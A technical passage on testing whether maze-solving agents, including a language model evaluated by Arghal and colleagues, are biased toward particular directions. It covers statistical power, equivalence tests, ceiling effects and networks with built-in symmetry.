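A tester can use the classifier that Lawrence and colleagues proposed to find out which case applies. Chiu (2023) gives a formal test for the same question in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*. The test requires a measure of distance between two distributions and a way to draw random symmetries, both easy to supply for small grids.

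### What this means for the language model

Arghal and colleagues do not state how they placed the start and the goal, either in the paper or in the documentation published with their code. They mention "varying complexities and start/goal configurations" when describing the episodes they used to decode the model's plans, which suggests that the positions were not fixed. Tabulating the starts and goals in the recorded episodes would be a way to check.

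If the placement was random and treated all directions alike, the comparisons for reflection and transposition could not have revealed a directional bias. If it also treated the start and the goal alike, neither could the comparison for swapping them. For rotation, only the mean difference had to be zero. The reported p-values do not help determine whether the agent is biased, because on symmetric mazes they would be as unremarkable for a biased agent as for an unbiased one.

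This also affects what the study can show about reading order. After a quarter turn or a transposition, a model that had trouble with vertical corridors would do worse on some mazes and better on others. These changes cancel in the average if the original mazes had a balanced mix of vertical and horizontal corridors, so the comparison is evidence against such a weakness only if the mix was uneven.

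The model's high accuracy limits how large a directional bias could be. It averaged about 87% over all mazes. If half of them had the goal on each side, the gap could be at most about 26 points, with 100% accuracy on one side and 74% on the other. On the 7 × 7 grids, where accuracy was 97.3%, the gap could be no more than about 5 points, but on the densest mazes, where accuracy was 66.6%, it could be as large as 67 points.

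### Comparisons that reveal the bias

The simplest remedy is to group the results by goal direction. In each mirrored pair, the tester subtracts the score with the goal on the left from the score with the goal on the right, regardless of which version came first. For the agent in the example, every difference is now +40 points, and the signed-rank test will easily detect the bias. Pairing still helps because the two versions have the same walls and path length, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

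The tester has to choose the grouping in advance, and a bias may depend on a different feature, such as the direction of the first opening or which side the dead ends are on. Trying many groupings until one gives a significant result would produce false alarms.

Comparing the sizes of the differences, regardless of sign, avoids having to guess the feature. The mirrored pairs in the example differ by 40 points on average, but chance alone would produce some difference. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every maze, two sets of ten episodes on the same maze differ by about 16 points on average. The tester should therefore run the original maze twice and check whether the mirrored version differs from the first run by more than the second run does. With ten episodes, the chance difference is about 10 points at a 90% success rate and 18 points at 50%, so using a single figure for all mazes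 could mislead.

Here is how the two agents compare, with ten episodes on each version of each maze:

| What the tester calculates | 70% in both directions | 90% right, 50% left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success on originals | 70% | 70% |
| Mean success on mirrored copies | 70% | 70% |
| Mean difference, copy minus original | 0 points | 0 points |
| Mean difference, goal right minus goal left | 0 points | 40 points |
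| Mean size of difference, ignoring sign | 16 points | 40 points |

A left-right mirror can reveal a preference for right over left but not for up over down. To cover all directions, the tester can run the agent on the whole orbit of each maze, usually eight versions, and calculate the variance of the eight success rates. Part of this variance is sampling noise. For a version with observed success rate q over n episodes, an unbiased estimate of the noise variance is q(1 − q)/(n − 1). Subtracting the average of these eight estimates leaves an estimate of the variance due to real differences between the versions.

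Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on four of the eight versions and 50% on the other four. With ten episodes each, the observed variance will be about 0.063 on average, of which 0.017 is sampling noise. The remaining 0.046 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 points. For an agent that does equally well on all eight versions, this remainder averages zero. A single orbit gives only a rough estimate, so the tester would average over many.

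All these calculations use scores. To test equivariance, the tester has to compare actions instead. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, use a measure they call symmetry loss. For each state s in an episode, it takes the squared distance between the transformed action and the action the policy chooses in the transformed state:

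‖g π(s) − π(gs)‖².

The loss sums the squared distance between the transformed action and the agent's action in the mirrored state over each episode, then averages that sum over many episodes. In the robotics work, π(s) is a set of commands to a robot. In a grid world, it can be the vector of the four action probabilities. If an agent always moves right, a left-right mirror transforms its action to "left", but the agent still chooses "right" in the mirrored state. The squared distance is then 2, the largest possible value.

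Some disagreement between actions is harmless, as when two moves are equally good. Mittal and colleagues describe a similar case in a four-legged robot standing still. Its posture is its own mirror image, so a perfectly symmetric policy could not lift the right front foot to take a first step. A tester can leave out such states or count only disagreements in which at least one action is a mistake.

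### Robots that prefer one side

Mittal and colleagues found strong directional habits in simulated robots, using a comparison that can reveal them. They trained policies for four tasks, each with goals that are equivalent under a symmetry. In one task, the four-legged robot ANYmal has to climb onto a box that may be in front of it or behind it. In another, it has to push a cube to a target. The other two tasks are balancing a pole on a cart and turning a cube to a desired position with a three-fingered hand.

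They trained one set of policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with PPO plus mirrored or rotated copies of the robot's experience. Then they ran each policy 500 times on each goal and reported the largest gap in average return between equivalent goals.

| Task | Plain: average return | Plain: largest gap | With copies: average return | With copies: largest gap |
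|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | −2.507 | 0.353 | −1.928 | 0.003 |
| Climbing a box | 15.544 | 1.022 | 17.462 | 0.124 |
| Pushing a cube | 16.331 | 2.255 | 18.373 | 0.424 |
| Turning a cube by hand | 2153.343 | 75.752 | 2285.125 | 7.884 |

Each goal keeps its own label here, such as "in front" or "behind", so results for different goals cannot cancel out. The largest gap is an imperfect statistic because chance alone makes it greater than zero, and more so when more goals are compared. But the policies trained with copies had much smaller gaps after the same number of runs, which suggests that chance explains little of the plain policies' gaps.

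The climbing policies trained without copies usually learned to climb in only one direction, always with the same leg first. When the box was on the wrong side, the robot turned round, climbed, then turned again on top to face the required way. The robot still gets onto the box, so a success rate might show no difference. Even the return differs by only about 7% of its average, although the movements are quite different. On the real robot, these fast turns often caused missteps and perception failures, so the habit is more serious than the gap in return suggests.

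In the pushing task, Mittal and colleagues trained the policy with the cube and its target placed uniformly around the robot, but it still typically pushed with the same two limbs and turned the robot to use them. They report that once an asymmetry appears, further training tends to magnify it. An evaluation with the same uniform placement would use a symmetric set of tasks, so comparing the original tasks with their rotated copies would give an average difference of zero even though the policy is biased.

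### Formal tests of symmetry

*Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) presents statistical tests of whether the distribution of an outcome Y given an input X respects a symmetry. If X is a maze, the hypothesis is invariance when Y is success or failure and equivariance when Y is a move.

If the mazes themselves are symmetric, Chiu and colleagues show that the tester can examine mazes and outcomes jointly with a simple randomisation test. Take 300 random mazes with one episode each, and calculate the difference in success rate between mazes with the goal on the right and mazes with the goal on the left. Then go through the records, mirror each maze with probability one half while keeping its recorded result, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this B times. If k of the repetitions give a difference at least as large as the real one, ignoring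 sign, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(1 + B).

If mirroring has no effect on the agent's chances, the altered records are as likely as the real ones, so the real difference should not stand out. For the agent with success rates of 90% and 50%, the real difference is about 40 points, while the difference in the altered records is typically about 4. With 999 repetitions, the p-value would almost certainly be 0.001, the smallest possible. The method keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of mazes.

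This test does not require running the agent on any mirrored mazes. It keeps track of which result belongs to which maze, so it can rely on the same symmetry of the originals that makes the paired comparison uninformative. If some orientations are more common than others among the originals, Chiu and colleagues offer a more complicated version that estimates how often each occurs. A tester who controls the mazes can avoid needing that version by applying a random symmetry to each maze before running the agent.

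An even quicker check for moves is to count how often the agent's first move is "left" and how often it is "right". On symmetric mazes, an equivariant agent must choose each equally often, so a clear imbalance reveals a bias. No such check exists for success, because a success is still a success when the maze is mirrored. The counts can also miss a bias that reverses between types of maze, such as favouring right in small mazes and left in large ones, so it is safer to test mazes and moves together.

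Chiu and colleagues tried their tests on simulated particle collisions, where theory predicts that the momenta of two particles rotate together. With samples of 100 collisions, the tests wrongly rejected this symmetry in at most 0.5% of 1,000 repetitions. When the researchers broke the symmetry by shuffling the second particles between collisions, the randomisation tests rejected it in about 90% of repetitions.

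The researchers also applied the method to two identical neural networks that classify handwritten digits, only one of which had trained on rotated images. The tests needed only the images and the networks' predictions. After 30 passes through the training data, the tests rejected rotation invariance for the network trained on rotated images about 5% of the time, as expected for a network that has the symmetry. The rejection rate for the other network did not clearly settle at any value. The researchers warn against testing repeatedly during training and trusting any single result, because each additional test raises the risk of a false alarm.

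An agent may respect some symmetries of the grid and not others. Christie and Aston (2023), in *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices*, search for the largest group of symmetries that leaves an average outcome unchanged. Applied to mazes, such a search could show that an agent's success rate stays the same when the mazes are mirrored top to bottom but changes when they are mirrored left to right. The search can be short on a square grid, because repeatedly combining the left-to-right mirror and one diagonal reflection produces all eight symmetries. If the success rate in every maze stays the same under those two reflections, it stays the same under all eight.

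## How many grids and episodes a claim of no difference needs

Even a comparison that can reveal a directional bias will do so only with enough data. A report of "no significant difference" means little unless we know how large a difference the test would probably have detected.

### Significance and power

A significance test can give a false positive or miss a real difference. The usual threshold of 0.05 limits only the rate of false positives. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers often plan for 80%.

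Suppose a tester wants to compare success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured over its own set of n independent episodes. For 80% power at the usual threshold, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Telling 90% from 80% takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 episodes per condition. With 50 per condition, the power is about 29%, so the test would miss this 10-point difference in roughly seven experiments out of ten. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many episodes.

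With only five pairs, a two-sided signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however large the differences are. Even if an agent does worse on the transformed copy in all five, the p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, the smallest possible. At least six pairs are needed to get below 0.05.

A perfect score on few episodes is also weak evidence. An agent with a true success rate of 74% will succeed in all of ten episodes about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The textbook error bar doesn't show this uncertainty, because the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed success rate and n is the number of episodes, and this is zero when q is 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such error bars are usually too narrow for small tests of language models. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For ten successes in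 ten episodes, the 95% Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two variants of a reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches a simulated robot to run, training each variant five times. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the p-value was 0.1. They calculated that a test of this size had a 51% chance of missing a true difference as large as the one observed. With ten training runs per variant, the p-value was 0.0037, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first test that the variants perform equally.

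Robotics researchers face the same problem because each trial takes time and someone has to reset the scene. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting. In one of their experiments, a robot had to put a carrot on a plate in two settings that differed in how often distracting objects lay nearby. The same policy succeeded in 59 of 100 trials in one setting and 68 of 100 in the other. None of the statistical tests they tried showed whether the true rates differed. By the formula above, detecting a real difference of this size would take about 445 trials per setting.

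The carrot experiment used sequential tests, which let the researcher check the results after every trial and stop early if the evidence is strong. Repeating an ordinary test as trials come in raises the false alarm rate above 5%, and so does adding trials because the first result was not significant. If the evidence is still weak when the trials run out, the sequential test's result is "no decision", which is more accurate than "no difference".

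### What counts as one observation

The formula assumes independent episodes. Ten episodes in the same maze share the same walls and traps, so they are not independent evidence about mazes in general. In the extreme case, a deterministic agent in a deterministic maze produces the same episode ten times.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If a sample contains V observations from each source, and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same source, the variance of the average is larger than for independent observations by a factor of

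1 + (V − 1)ρ.

Here each maze is a source. If ρ is 0.5, ten episodes in each of ten mazes have a design effect of 5.5, so the 100 episodes give about as precise an estimate of the agent's average success as 18 episodes, each in a different maze.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on a language model that solved school mathematics problems made from templates, each of which yields many variants of one question. The score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. In the second case, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

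In a symmetry test, the difference between a maze and its transformed copy cancels the difficulty that the two have in common. But the agent's reaction to the transformation may still vary from maze to maze. If σ is the standard deviation of the true differences, G the number of mazes, E the number of episodes on each version and p the success rate, the standard error of the average difference is

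√[(σ² + 2p(1 − p)/E) / G].

More episodes per maze shrink only the second term, while more mazes shrink both. For example, with 300 mazes, ten episodes per version, 80% success and σ = 20 points, the standard error is 1.5 points. Doubling the episodes per version lowers it to 1.4 points, while doubling the mazes adds the same number of episodes and lowers it to 1.1.

Treating episodes as the unit of analysis can also create false alarms. The agent from the previous section succeeds 90% of the time with the goal on the right and 50% with it on the left, but on randomly generated mazes the average difference between originals and mirrored copies is zero. With 300 such pairs and ten episodes per maze, a test that treats the 3,000 original and 3,000 mirrored episodes as independent will find a significant difference about 36% of the time. A test on the 300 paired differences keeps the rate at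 5%. Arghal and colleagues correctly averaged over the ten episodes before testing the 300 pairs. The eight versions of one maze should likewise count as one orbit, not eight mazes.

Results vary between training runs as well as between grids and episodes. A learning algorithm starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same settings can produce quite different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. A test comparing the groups gave p = 0.0016, although only the random seeds differed. Colas and colleagues got a similar false positive, with p = 0.031, when they compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm.

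In the years that followed, three to ten runs remained common. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games. They found that comparing algorithms reliably by their median score across games, then the usual summary, took 50 to 100 runs. They recommended reporting confidence intervals instead of whether a result is significant, and averaging the middle half of the scores, which takes fewer runs to estimate precisely. Language model training still has the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. With that much variation, confirming a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99.

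The number of training runs a symmetry test needs depends on the claim. Arghal and colleagues tested one finished model, and their result concerns that model, so it requires no further runs. A claim that a training method produces unbiased agents requires testing many agents from separate runs. One run may produce an agent that prefers left and the next an agent that prefers right. These biases would cancel in an average, so the tester should first measure the size of each agent's bias, ignoring its direction.

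### Ties and ceilings in the maze study

The signed-rank test drops every pair with a difference of zero, so each p-value in the maze study is based on fewer than the full 300 pairs. Arghal and colleagues do not report how many pairs were tied, but we can estimate the number from what they published.

A two-sided p-value corresponds to a z-score, the distance of the result from zero in standard errors. For rotation and success rate, p = 0.311 gives z = 1.01. Arghal and colleagues do not say which effect size they calculated, but two are common for this test. One is r = z/√n, where n is the number of untied pairs, so n = (z/r)². With the reported effect size of 0.103, that gives 97 pairs. The other is the rank-biserial correlation, the difference between the positive and negative rank sums divided by their total. For this one, z² ≈ r²(0.75n + 0.375), which gives 128 pairs.

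| Comparison | z | Untied pairs if r = z/√n | Untied pairs if r is rank-biserial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, reflection | 0.55 | 87 | 116 |
| Success, rotation | 1.01 | 97 | 128 |
| Success, start and goal swapped | 0.86 | 102 | 135 |
| Accuracy, reflection | 0.27 | 155 | 206 |
| Accuracy, rotation | 0.20 | 163 | 217 |
| Accuracy, transposition | 0.52 | 154 | 205 |
| Accuracy, start and goal swapped | 1.34 | 152 | 202 |

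These figures assume that the software computed p from the normal approximation, and they ignore a small correction for differences of equal size. The table omits success under transposition because its effect size, 0.006, is rounded too coarsely to be useful. If all 300 pairs had counted under the first formula, the effect size for success under reflection would have been 0.032 instead of the reported 0.059. Within each column, the estimates for each measure also agree fairly well, as they should if the reconstruction is right.

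Between 55% and 70% of the pairs were probably tied on success. Chance alone would not produce so many, since two sets of ten episodes tie in only 22% of pairs if an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every maze. The most likely explanation is that the model solved most mazes every time in both versions, and perhaps failed some every time. At density 0, where every move was optimal on the original grids, the fifty pairs could differ only if the model did worse on the copy.

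This is a ceiling effect. A transformation may make a maze harder for the agent without lowering its score, because the step limit in this study leaves the agent steps to spare. Running more episodes helps little. A harder maze or a finer measure helps more. Accuracy is a finer measure than success, which explains why it left more pairs untied.

A finer measure of performance can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) compared two robot policies on five simulated tasks, first by success or failure and then by partial credit for completed steps. The comparison needed 1,280 trials in total with success or failure, even using a sequential test designed for that measure, and 598 with partial credit. But partial credit doesn't help when a task is so easy that both policies get the maximum score. Two learning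 algorithms trained to balance a pendulum earned the maximum reward in every trial, so more trials could not have separated them.

The number of ties can also rule out some biases. The agent with 90% success on one side and 50% on the other would tie on only about 2% of mirrored pairs, so GPT-OSS-20B cannot have had a bias like that across all the mazes. It could still have had one on the hundred or so mazes where its success rate changed. A tester should therefore report the number of ties and how many of them were perfect scores on both sides.

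### What 300 mazes can detect

A test has 80% power to detect an average difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 plus 0.84. The table gives this difference for several parts of the maze study, with ten episodes on each version. The figures include only the randomness of the episodes, which assumes that the transformation changes the agent's chances by the same amount in every maze. The last column refers to an equivalence test, explained below.

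| Mazes | Success rate | Standard error | Detectable difference | Observed difference that passes a 5-point equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (whole study) | 80% | 1.0 points | 2.9 points | up to 3.3 points |
| 60 (one grid size) | 80% | 2.3 points | 6.5 points | up to 1.2 points |
| 10 (one size and density) | 80% | 5.7 points | 16 points | none |
| 10 (one size and density) | 50% | 7.1 points | 20 points | none |

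With all 300 mazes, the study could detect a fairly small change in average success, but with only the ten mazes of a single size and density, the change would have to be very large. At 50% success, it would have to be nearer 22 percentage points if the test also has to estimate the spread from the ten differences. A small subset is therefore least informative about the hardest mazes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

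The smallest detectable change grows if the agent's reaction varies between mazes. For the agent with 90% and 50% success, the differences vary so much that a test on 300 mazes could detect only an average change of about 7 points or more. Mazes that the agent always solves lower the smallest detectable change because they add no noise. If the agent always solves two thirds of the mazes and solves the others 40% of the time, its average is again 80%, but the smallest detectable change falls to about 2 points. However, if success can change only in the harder third, an average change of 2 points means a change of 6 points in each of those mazes.

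### How to support a claim of equality

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tries to rule out anything larger. With a margin of 5 points, the test has to reject two hypotheses: that success on the copies is at least 5 points lower, and that it is at least 5 points higher. Each gets its own one-sided test at the 0.05 level. The procedure amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the average difference and checking that all of it lies between −5 and +5:

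average difference ± 1.645 × standard error.

With a standard error of 1.0 points, the interval extends 1.7 points to each side, so any observed difference up to 3.3 points passes. With ten mazes at 50% success, it extends 11.6 points to each side, so even an observed difference of zero would fail. An ordinary test on those ten mazes would probably find no significant difference, while the equivalence test would show that the data cannot support equality to within 5 points. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, a tester would need about 170 mazes at 50% success or 110 at 80% success, again with ten episodes per version and no variation between mazes.

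Arghal and colleagues did not run an equivalence test or report the average differences that one requires, but their claim about average success might well pass. Rotation gave the largest z-score for success of any symmetry, 1.01. If the average difference was also about 1.01 standard errors from zero, the far end of its 90% interval is 2.66 standard errors from zero. That is less than 5 points if the standard error is below 1.9 points, which means a standard deviation below 33 points across the 300 differences. Most of the differences were probably zero, so the others would typically have to be 50 to 57 points, such as a fall from nine successes in ten to four, for the overall standard deviation to reach 33 points. Differences that large seem unlikely in a typical untied pair, since at 50% success the randomness of the episodes produces a standard deviation of only 22 points.

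The recorded episodes would be enough to test a claim of no difference, because anyone can calculate the average difference and its standard error from them. Passing would still be evidence only about the average, and a biased agent would also tend to pass if each maze were as likely to occur as its mirror image.

The tester has to justify the choice of margin. Five points may be small compared with the 33-point drop in accuracy between the emptiest and the densest mazes, but for an agent that succeeds 98% of the time, it would allow the failure rate to rise from 2% to almost 7%. The tester also has to state the margin before seeing the results, since a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to support a claim of no difference.

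An equivalence test can also pass too easily when scores are at the ceiling. If the agent succeeds in all ten episodes on both versions of ten easy mazes, every difference is zero, so the estimated standard error is zero and the test passes at any margin. Bowyer and colleagues warn about the same collapse of error bars. In their simulations of paired comparisons, the standard intervals were too narrow in small samples, and their Bayesian method for paired data did much better. The tester can take a 90% interval from that method and compare it with the margin in the same way.

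### The worst mazes

An agent can pass an equivalence test on the average and still fail completely in a few mazes. Suppose rotation makes no difference in 98% of mazes but reduces success from 100% to zero in the other 2%. Average success falls by 2 points, which is within the margin. With 300 random mazes, about six would show the failure, and the chance of seeing at least one is 99.8%. With ten mazes, that chance is only 18%. It can't be calculated this way for hand-made mazes, because they contain only the difficulties their designer thought of.

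Conditional value at risk, a tail measure from finance, summarizes performance on these cases directly. It is the average success rate on the worst α% of a large random sample of mazes. At α = 100 it is the ordinary average, and at α = 2 it would be zero for the rotated mazes in the example.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) uses this measure to compare ways of choosing training problems for agents in grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. One method, PLR⊥, trains the agent on randomly generated problems that it can solve but has not yet mastered. Another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to such problems to create new ones. The two methods had similar results on 150 hand-designed problems and similar averages on a large random sample, but agents trained with ACCEL did consistently better on the worst problems in that sample.

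In a symmetry test, the tester can rank the mazes by how much the success rate falls after the transformation and report the average fall in the worst 2% or 10% of mazes. This would also reveal an agent that does well only when the goal is on the right.

Some of the mazes with the worst results will be there only by chance. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every maze, and the tester runs ten episodes on each, the worst tenth of the mazes will show an average success rate of about 56%. The tester can avoid this error by using the first ten episodes only to choose the mazes, then running new episodes on the ones chosen. This agent's average would return to about 80%, while an agent with a real weakness in those mazes would fail in them again.

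## Networks that pass by construction

All of these tests are informative only if the agent could have failed them. An agent whose network has a symmetry built in cannot fail a test of that symmetry, so running more mazes only measures a guaranteed result more precisely.

### How to put symmetry into a policy

The simplest method is data augmentation. The designer adds rotated and mirrored copies of the training mazes, changes the correct moves to match, and leaves the network as it is. In reinforcement learning, this can go wrong if the copies come from recorded experience. PPO, for example, learns from moves its own policy chose, and compares each move's new probability with its probability when the agent made it. The policy might rarely choose the copied move in the rotated maze, which would make the comparison invalid. Theile, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Equivariant Ensembles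 and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* that this form of augmentation is unsound unless the policy is already equivariant, in which case the copies add nothing. Letting the agent act in the rotated mazes avoids the problem, but gives it more mazes to learn.

A second method averages the network's outputs over the orbit of the maze. If G is the set of symmetries and |G| their number, the new policy is

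π̄(a | s) = (1/|G|) Σ π(ga | gs), summed over all g in G.

This method runs the network on transformed copies of the maze, reverses the transformation on each answer, and averages the results. Suppose a network is biased toward moving right, and right is also the best move in the original maze. The table shows its probabilities for right, up, left and down, in that order.

| Version of the maze | Network's output | Output turned back |
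|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Half turn | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Quarter turn clockwise | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.45, 0.175, 0.2, 0.175 |

In the second row, "up" in the rotated maze corresponds to "right" in the original, so the 0.4 for "up" becomes 0.4 for "right". If the agent starts in the rotated maze instead, the same four mazes go through the network in a different order. The probability of "up" is now the average of the four numbers previously averaged for "right", so it is again 0.45. The original network chose the best move with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.3 or 0.4 in the others, while the averaged policy chooses it with probability 0.45 in all four.

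Theile and colleagues prove the general case with the same argument. For any symmetry h, as g ranges over the whole group, so does gh, so the sum for (hs, ha) contains the same terms as the sum for (s, a). The proof holds for any network weights.

A third method constrains the weights themselves. Let W be the matrix of weights in one layer, L the matrix that applies a symmetry to the layer's input, and K the matrix that applies it to the output. The layer is equivariant if

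KW = WL for every symmetry.

Van der Pol and colleagues obtain such layers by replacing W with the average of K⁻¹WL over the group. The whole network satisfies the condition if every layer does and the functions between the layers also preserve the symmetry. The usual functions do, because they act on each number separately.

The constraint leaves fewer weights to learn. Without it, a single layer that takes a 3 × 3 picture of the goal's position around the agent and scores each of the four moves has 9 × 4 = 36 weights. If the constraint covers the four rotations, the weight from "goal on the right" to "move right" must equal the weight from "goal above" to "move up", and likewise for every other set of weights related by rotation. The 36 weights then fall into groups of four equal weights, which leaves nine free values, or six if the constraint also covers mirror images.

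A designer can also put every maze into a standard orientation before the network receives it. A program could write out all eight rotations and reflections of the maze as text, give the network the one that comes first alphabetically, and then undo the transformation on the network's answer. If a maze is its own mirror image, however, two different transformations produce the same text, and undoing them may give different answers.

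### An untrained network passes every symmetry test

The proof for orbit averaging holds for any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. An untrained network usually gives the four moves similar probabilities and wanders. If the probabilities are equal, it reaches the goal of the 3 × 3 maze from the first section within six moves in only 2.2% of episodes. The six-move limit is 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, as in the study by Arghal and colleagues.

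An equivariant network has the same success rate in all eight versions of the maze, so the paired differences and the variance over the orbit are zero apart from sampling noise. Its symmetry loss is exactly zero, and with enough mazes it would pass an equivalence test.

Training does not necessarily change this. If a network has learned only to move right, averaging its policy over the four rotations gives each direction a probability of one quarter, which removes the directional bias but leaves a policy that does nothing useful.

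A pass is evidence that an agent follows the task only if an agent that does not follow it would probably fail. Suppose that task-following agents pass a test 95% of the time, and agents that rely on accidents of layout pass it 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the agent follows the task by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. For exactly equivariant networks, both kinds of agent pass 95% of the time, so a pass does not change the odds. GPT-OSS-20B has no such constraint, so its result can provide some information about what it learned.

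Many networks have only some symmetries built in. If a network has the four rotations built in but no reflections, mirroring its mazes tests what the agent learned, but rotating them only checks whether the code is correct. A report on a symmetry test should therefore state which symmetries the design guarantees.

### Experiments on rotated grids

Van der Pol and colleagues used built-in symmetry to speed up learning. In one task, agents had to catch prey on a 7 × 7 grid with wraparound edges. Over 20 training runs, networks with built-in rotational symmetry learned faster than ordinary convolutional networks. Symmetric networks also learned faster than augmented ones in the video game Pong, but in Breakout their advantage over an ordinary network was much smaller. These experiments measured learning speed and involved no shift between training and testing.

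Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023), in *Equivariant MuZero*, did test such a shift. MuZero is a program that learns a model of its environment and searches through imagined sequences of moves before acting. Deac and colleagues prove by induction that if MuZero's networks are equivariant, its search is too. All the search statistics start at zero, so they match in a maze and its rotated copy. If they match at one step, the search selects corresponding moves and updates the statistics by equal amounts, so they match at the next step. The search has to break ties at random, because a fixed rule such as "prefer up" would favour one direction.

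An equivariant version of MuZero and ordinary MuZero trained on five 14 × 14 mazes of a game like Pac-Man, with three training runs per design. Both were then tested on the same mazes, on rotated versions and on entirely different mazes. The equivariant agent earned the same average reward on the rotated mazes as on the originals and also did well on the different ones. Ordinary MuZero did much worse on both. The equivariant agent's advantage shrank when the agents trained on at least 100 mazes.

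Replacing the part of the program that proposes moves with an ordinary, non-equivariant network made little difference, but doing the same to the part that encodes the maze reduced performance to the level of ordinary MuZero.

Theile and colleagues compared several methods on one task, in which a drone moves over a grid map and has to photograph all the target zones, recharging when necessary, before it lands. They trained three agents per method on ten maps and tested them on rotated versions of those maps and on ten new ones. For some agents, training penalized any difference between the network's output and its average over the four rotations.

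| Method | Rotated maps: tasks solved | New maps: share of target zones covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58% | 71% |
| Training on rotated maps too | 100% | 84% |
| Orbit averaging | 100% | 86% |
| Penalty only | 100% | 79% |
| Averaging and penalty | 100% | 78% |

Every agent solved all the tasks on the unrotated training maps, so the rotation test exposed a real weakness in the ordinary agents. But the other four methods all scored perfectly on the rotated maps, so the test cannot show which of them will do better on new maps. Agents with both averaging and the penalty found the shortest routes on the training maps, rotated or not, but covered less of the new maps than agents with averaging alone. Theile and colleagues think this is because the agents specialised in the training maps.

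Route length, a finer measure, shows that not all the perfect scores came from equivariant policies. Agents trained with the penalty alone took routes that were 24% shorter than those of a simple planning rule on the original maps, but only 19% shorter on the rotated ones. Agents trained on rotated maps kept nearly the same route lengths, but in two example states their action probabilities differed clearly between rotations.

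*SiT* (Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara, 2024) builds rotations into a transformer and tests it on LavaCrossing, a grid world in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping into rivers of lava. The agent can move forward, backward, left or right. If these moves are relative to the way the agent faces, rotating the picture does not change the name of the correct move, but mirroring it swaps left and right. The network therefore does not have reflections built in. The table shows the average reward over 200 test episodes.

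| Test | Ordinary convolutional network | Transformer with built-in rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy levels, as in training | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Medium levels, as in training | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Rotated levels | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Goal moved to another corner | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Goal at a random position | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The ordinary network did slightly better than the transformer on the easy training levels and worse on the medium ones, but it failed completely on rotated levels. The transformer's design largely ensured that it would score about the same on rotated levels as on the originals. Weissenbacher and colleagues note that its built-in symmetries hold almost exactly before any training, so an untrained copy would also score about the same on both, though the scores would be low.

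### Training on some of the symmetries

An augmented network can fail on symmetries that were missing from its training. Weltevrede and colleagues prove a bound on how much performance it can lose. Their network copies the choices of a trained agent, a process called distillation, and the final policy averages the outputs of N such networks. Under strict assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, smooth dynamics and a teacher that is optimal in the training tasks, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most

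constant × (κA + B/√N),

where A and B depend on the network and the data. The number κ measures how far any symmetry in the test can be from the nearest one in training. For rotations in the plane, training on n evenly spaced angles gives κ = 2 sin(90°/n).

The idea was tested on the robot arm from the first section, whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the goal. Each number is an average over 20 runs of a single network.

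| Shoulder positions in training | Largest angle to the nearest one | κ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The training return is almost the same in all three rows, so it does not predict the difference in test return. With four positions in training, averaging more networks also raised the test return, from 0.78 for one network to 0.98 for a hundred.

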